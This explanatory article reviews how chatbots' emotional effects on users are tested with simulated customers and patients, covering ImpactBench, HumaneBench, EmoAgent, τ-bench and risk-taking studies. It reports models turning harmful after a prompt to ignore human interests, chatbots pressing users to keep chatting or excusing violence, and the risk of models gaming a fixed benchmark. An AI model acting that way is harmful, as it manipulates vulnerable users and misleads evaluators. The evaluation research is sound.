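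The tester writes a profile, such as a 34-year-old whose $90 headphones broke after five weeks and who has already phoned the shop twice. A model plays this character and chats with the returns chatbot for ten rounds. The tester asks the character to rate its anger before and after the chat, then repeats the procedure with several hundred profiles and all five versions of the chatbot.

A tester can restart a simulated customer from the same point and run both the rude and the polite chat, which no human study can do. The difference between the two final ratings is then the effect of the rudeness on that one simulated customer, apart from random variation that a few repeats would average out.

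That gap is useful only if real customers' ratings move in a similar way, which running more simulations can't establish. Simulating 100,000 customers would only tell a tester very precisely how one model simulates customers.

### Scoring the chatbot's behaviour

Most of the automated tests in this area don't ask the simulated user for a rating at all. They score what the chatbot does. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a large example with 809 metrics, each a behaviour that a judge can look for in a transcript. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as recommending professional mental health support, and 349 are undesirable, such as using pet names. Each metric has three situations, each in a teenage and an adult version, and a simulated user holds one conversation per version with each of ten models:

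809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

The simulated user has a hidden goal of drawing out the failure. A judge model then reads the conversation, and the chatbot passes if it shows a desirable behaviour or avoids an undesirable one. The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep chatting only 1.7% of the time.

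The conversations are stress tests, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often everyday emotional chats end in a plea to stay. MIT Media Lab also states that the scores don't directly measure effects on users. The judge's verdicts matched the majority of an outside expert panel in 83.3% of cases. But on some metrics the experts barely agreed with each other (0.121 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so those metrics may have no settled answer to check the judge against.

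HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, also scores behaviour. It tests 15 models in 800 situations, such as a teenager worrying about body image, and assesses qualities like honesty and respect for the user's attention, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. The models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but ForkLog reports that 67% of them began taking harmful actions after a simple prompt to ignore human interests. This finding is useful to anyone worried about a company turning a chatbot against its customers, but the benchmark doesn't measure how those customers would feel.

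*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which chatbots contributed to serious harm, including suicides and violence. The researchers expanded these into 2,160 scenarios and ran each with four models. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, rated every reply as improving the situation, worsening it or neither. It rated about 53% of the replies as improving the situation and 37% as worsening it. GPT-5 had the highest share of replies rated as improving, at 86.7%, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model popular for role-playing.

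The judge labels a reply "worsens" if it rates the reply as making further harm more likely. The label doesn't measure a change in the user. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages beforehand, and they get steadily more alarming whatever the chatbot replies, so no reply can calm or provoke the user. MIT Media Lab cites the study as evidence that models "worsened user outcomes", but the script fixed those outcomes in advance.

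The study does cover extreme anger. About 22% of the harmful replies encouraged or excused aggression, mostly in scenarios about homicide. In one, a teenager described shoving their father, who hit a table and went quiet. Google's Gemma 3 praised the teenager's courage. GPT-5 asked whether the father was breathing and gave instructions for calling an ambulance. The more dangerous reply is obvious without a questionnaire, and judging the text may be enough for replies this bad. It is harder to judge a reply such as "It's 30 days, as the page in front of you already explains" without asking the person who read it.

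Behaviour scores can also differ from what users report. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of people protested that its newer models were cold and had lost empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations. An automated judge gave the three models similar average empathy scores, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. The newer models were better at detecting a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice, and Keeman and Keeman think users mistook this shift for a loss of empathy.

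They may be right, or the empathy score may miss whatever those users were responding to. The protesters were self-selected, and some were probably upset about losing a familiar companion rather than about the new one's replies. Either way, a developer relying on the score would not have predicted the reaction.

### Scoring the simulated user

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring an emotional effect. GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, using profiles based on work by clinical psychologists. These simulated patients talked to four popular characters on Character.AI, such as Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive. Each patient filled in a standard clinical questionnaire before and after a ten-round conversation, and any rise in the symptom score counted as a deterioration.

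Characters could talk in one of two styles, Meow or Roar. Depression scores rose in 34% of Meow conversations and 45% of Roar conversations. Delusion scores rose in 92% and 95%, respectively.

This does measure a change in a user, though a simulated one. But Qiu and colleagues report no comparison condition, such as the same patient talking to a kind listener or not talking at all. The chat history was also still in GPT-4o's context when it filled in the second questionnaire, so ten rounds of gloomy conversation might raise the scores whoever the other speaker was. The delusion result is especially hard to interpret, because a measure that gets worse in more than 90% of conversations might also get worse after an emotionally neutral conversation.

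Another problem is that the depression questionnaire asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, which a short chat can't change. A real patient who answered it literally would give nearly the same answers before and after the chat. Real people's answers also shift with their current mood, but the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's answers shift by a similar amount.

A rise of one point on a 27-point scale is also very small. Qiu and colleagues also counted rises of five points or more, which clinicians consider meaningful. The worst result was for Alex Volkov in the Roar style, where 7 of 24 conversations (29.2%) showed such a rise, but all 24 involved just three simulated patients. In a later test of a safeguard on the same character and style, the rate without the safeguard was 9.4%. A developer comparing two chatbots on numbers like these could easily pick the wrong one.

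### Why test whole conversations

Single replies are much easier to score, but scoring them alone misses effects that build up over a conversation, such as anger at a fourth refusal. People also steer conversations in different directions, so a fixed list of prompts misses what happens once a chatbot starts responding to a particular person.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) recommends, on clinical grounds, scoring every turn of a conversation. Users who develop delusions or reach a suicidal crisis tend to do so over days or weeks, and a score for the final message doesn't show when things began to go wrong. Scoring every turn shows when a risky pattern first appears and whether the chatbot corrects it. Even the longer tests are short by clinical standards. One benchmark for psychosis uses 12 turns, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges.

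Developers have begun to test models over longer conversations. According to Morrin, OpenAI published a 40-turn evaluation of conversations about suicide and self-harm in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation got longer, while the October version did not. Anthropic published multi-turn results on the same subject that December, but only as overall averages. These tests, like OpenAI's emotional reliance test and the main measure in its GPT-6 Astra system card, score the model's behavior and do not measure a user's anger or the risks the user takes afterwards.

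Designers of longer tests must choose between scripted and responsive simulated users. A scripted user sends every chatbot the same messages, which makes the comparison fair, but it can't react to the replies. A responsive user can, but the conversations may then differ so much that one chatbot scores worse only because its user happened to raise a harder subject. As a compromise, ImpactBench has its users raise certain points at set turns and improvise in between. With this method, disagreement between repeated runs over which points came up fell from 18.9% to 6.1%.

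Even a full transcript leaves out the person's state of mind. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things while one is calm and the other highly agitated, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people after a chat how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and then to track their sleep and behaviour.

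### Can a model play an angry customer?

The best evidence comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a standard test in which a simulated customer asks a chatbot to change a flight or return an order. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer across the same 165 tasks, with the same chatbot.

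The simulated customers were too nice. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and it almost never wrote a short message, while 29% of people's messages were short. When something went wrong, people sometimes wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while GPT-4o was more likely to try something else, such as offering a different email address. This made the tasks easier for the chatbot, which completed 63.6% of them with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

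To summarise the gap, Zhou and colleagues compare how often people and models do various things. The score for each is

2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates) × 100,

so GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48 out of 100. They combine many such scores with measures of task success and of the ratings customers gave afterwards. The best simulator reached 76.0, compared with 92.7 when they scored groups of people against each other.

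On reactions to errors, which include accusations and emotional language, GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 and people scored 93.5. The score compares overall rates, so a simulator could score well by using the right amount of angry language but with the wrong chatbots. For example, if people get angry after a third refusal and the simulator produces angry language at random, their rates can be identical, but the simulator would be useless for choosing between two versions of a chatbot.

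The people in this comparison were also playing parts, and none of them had actually lost 90 dollars. Real customers are probably angrier, so the scores may understate how much the simulators differ from them.

Telling a simulator to be less polite may not make it more realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar approach on 50 tasks, giving GPT-5-mini a profile based on their findings. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people or users also did worse than the best general models.

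Instructions create a deeper problem for a test of emotional effects. If the profile tells the model to get angry after the third refusal, the tester has decided the result in advance. If the profile doesn't mention anger, the model's tendency to be polite may hide a real effect. The tester needs a simulated user whose anger depends on the chatbot's behavior as a person's would, and matching people's average level of anger doesn't guarantee that.

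The ratings afterwards had a similar bias. GPT-5.1 rated the chatbot as more human-like than people did, by about 55% of the width of the scale, and also gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. A simulator that rates every chatbot highly is little help in identifying the ones that annoy people, although the ranking of chatbots would stay the same if simulators overrated them all equally.

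### Can a model take risks like an angry person?

Testing the later behaviour as well would require a simulated user that gets angry and then gambles as an angry person would. In a similar study, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four small open models imagine a scene that would provoke an emotion, without naming the emotion, and then play the Iowa Gambling Task. The player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money overall.

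On average, the imagined emotions made no significant difference to the models' choices. Anger had clear effects only in some combinations of model and set-up, and in different directions. With the simplest set-up, an angry Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier than a neutral one (d = −1.29), while an angry GPT-oss-20b settled later (d = 0.85). With 12 combinations, an isolated effect could be due to chance, but the Qwen result (p = 0.0003) probably isn't. A tester who used only one of these two models would conclude either that anger makes people commit too soon or the opposite, depending on the model.

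Ho and colleagues found no average effect and describe this as a difference from humans. But they compare the models with people in an earlier study of happy and sad moods, which can't show how the models differ from angry people. They also tested whether an emotional scene changes a model's own choices, which isn't quite the same as asking it to predict someone else's. A larger model with a detailed profile might do better.

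Models and people differ in how they take risks, even when no emotion is involved. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people the same three tasks: steering a drone, assessing patients and investing money. They asked how dangerous each situation seemed and recorded how the person or model responded. People ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models were close together near the middle.

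These models played without an assigned profile, and giving them different profiles might make their choices more varied. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of real survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and had the models answer the same lottery questions. Both models chose more cautiously than the respondents had. This may be partly because the prompt told the models to carefully weigh the expected income against the risks. Both models are also old by now.

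If simulated users are always a little too cautious, the error largely cancels when a developer compares two chatbots, but too little variety among them still distorts the comparison. Suppose a rude chatbot adds one pump per balloon for both people and simulated users. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 8 pumps, Cohen's d is 1/8, or about 0.13. If the simulated users' scores have a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.5, so the same change looks four times as large. The simulated group also lacks users as bold as the boldest people, who are perhaps the most likely to do something dangerous.

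### When a score would count as evidence

None of these studies compared the anger that simulated users reported with the anger of real people after the same chats. Researchers could do this with fairly little new data collection, because the human ratings sometimes exist already. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, for instance, blunt advice led to anger ratings about 0.7 points higher than polite advice did. Simulated participants who read the same messages should produce a similar gap, and the simulation would fail this test if the gap were zero or three points.

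The published results may have been in a model's training data, though, so a fairer test uses a new experiment and records the simulator's prediction before anyone collects the human data. A simulator could also produce its own version of a demand effect if its prompt reveals that it is in the "rude" group. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers have checked simulations against human data. One consumer study in the review simulated individual answers without revealing the experiment's design, and separately asked the model to estimate the experiment's effect.

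Matching one experiment isn't enough for a benchmark that has to rank new chatbots. A developer could randomly assign 1,000 people to ten versions and check whether the versions with worse benchmark scores make people angrier. With only ten versions, the correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The human averages are noisy too. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for 100 people has a standard error of 3. If the versions' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, then even a perfect benchmark would correlate with the measured averages at only about

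√(5² / (5² + 3²)) = 0.86.

The benchmark should also predict anger better than an ordinary toxicity score does, since otherwise the developer could just use the toxicity score. The benchmark should show no effect when the chatbot only gives the opening hours.

A benchmark that passed all this could stop working once developers trained their models on it. A model might learn to avoid the phrases that upset the simulator but annoy people in other ways. Morrin raises this worry about fixed sets of test prompts, and it also applies to a fixed simulated customer. Developers would have to repeat part of the human comparison after training. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators to compare many systems, then having people try a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking.

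With that support, a bad score would be reasonable evidence that a chatbot makes people angrier, though it wouldn't by itself show that the anger is a harm. Simulated measures of risk-taking are further from having such support, because there is so little human evidence to check the simulator against. Ferrer and colleagues' pooled estimate for the balloon task is so imprecise that simulated effects of anger of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 would all be consistent with the human data.
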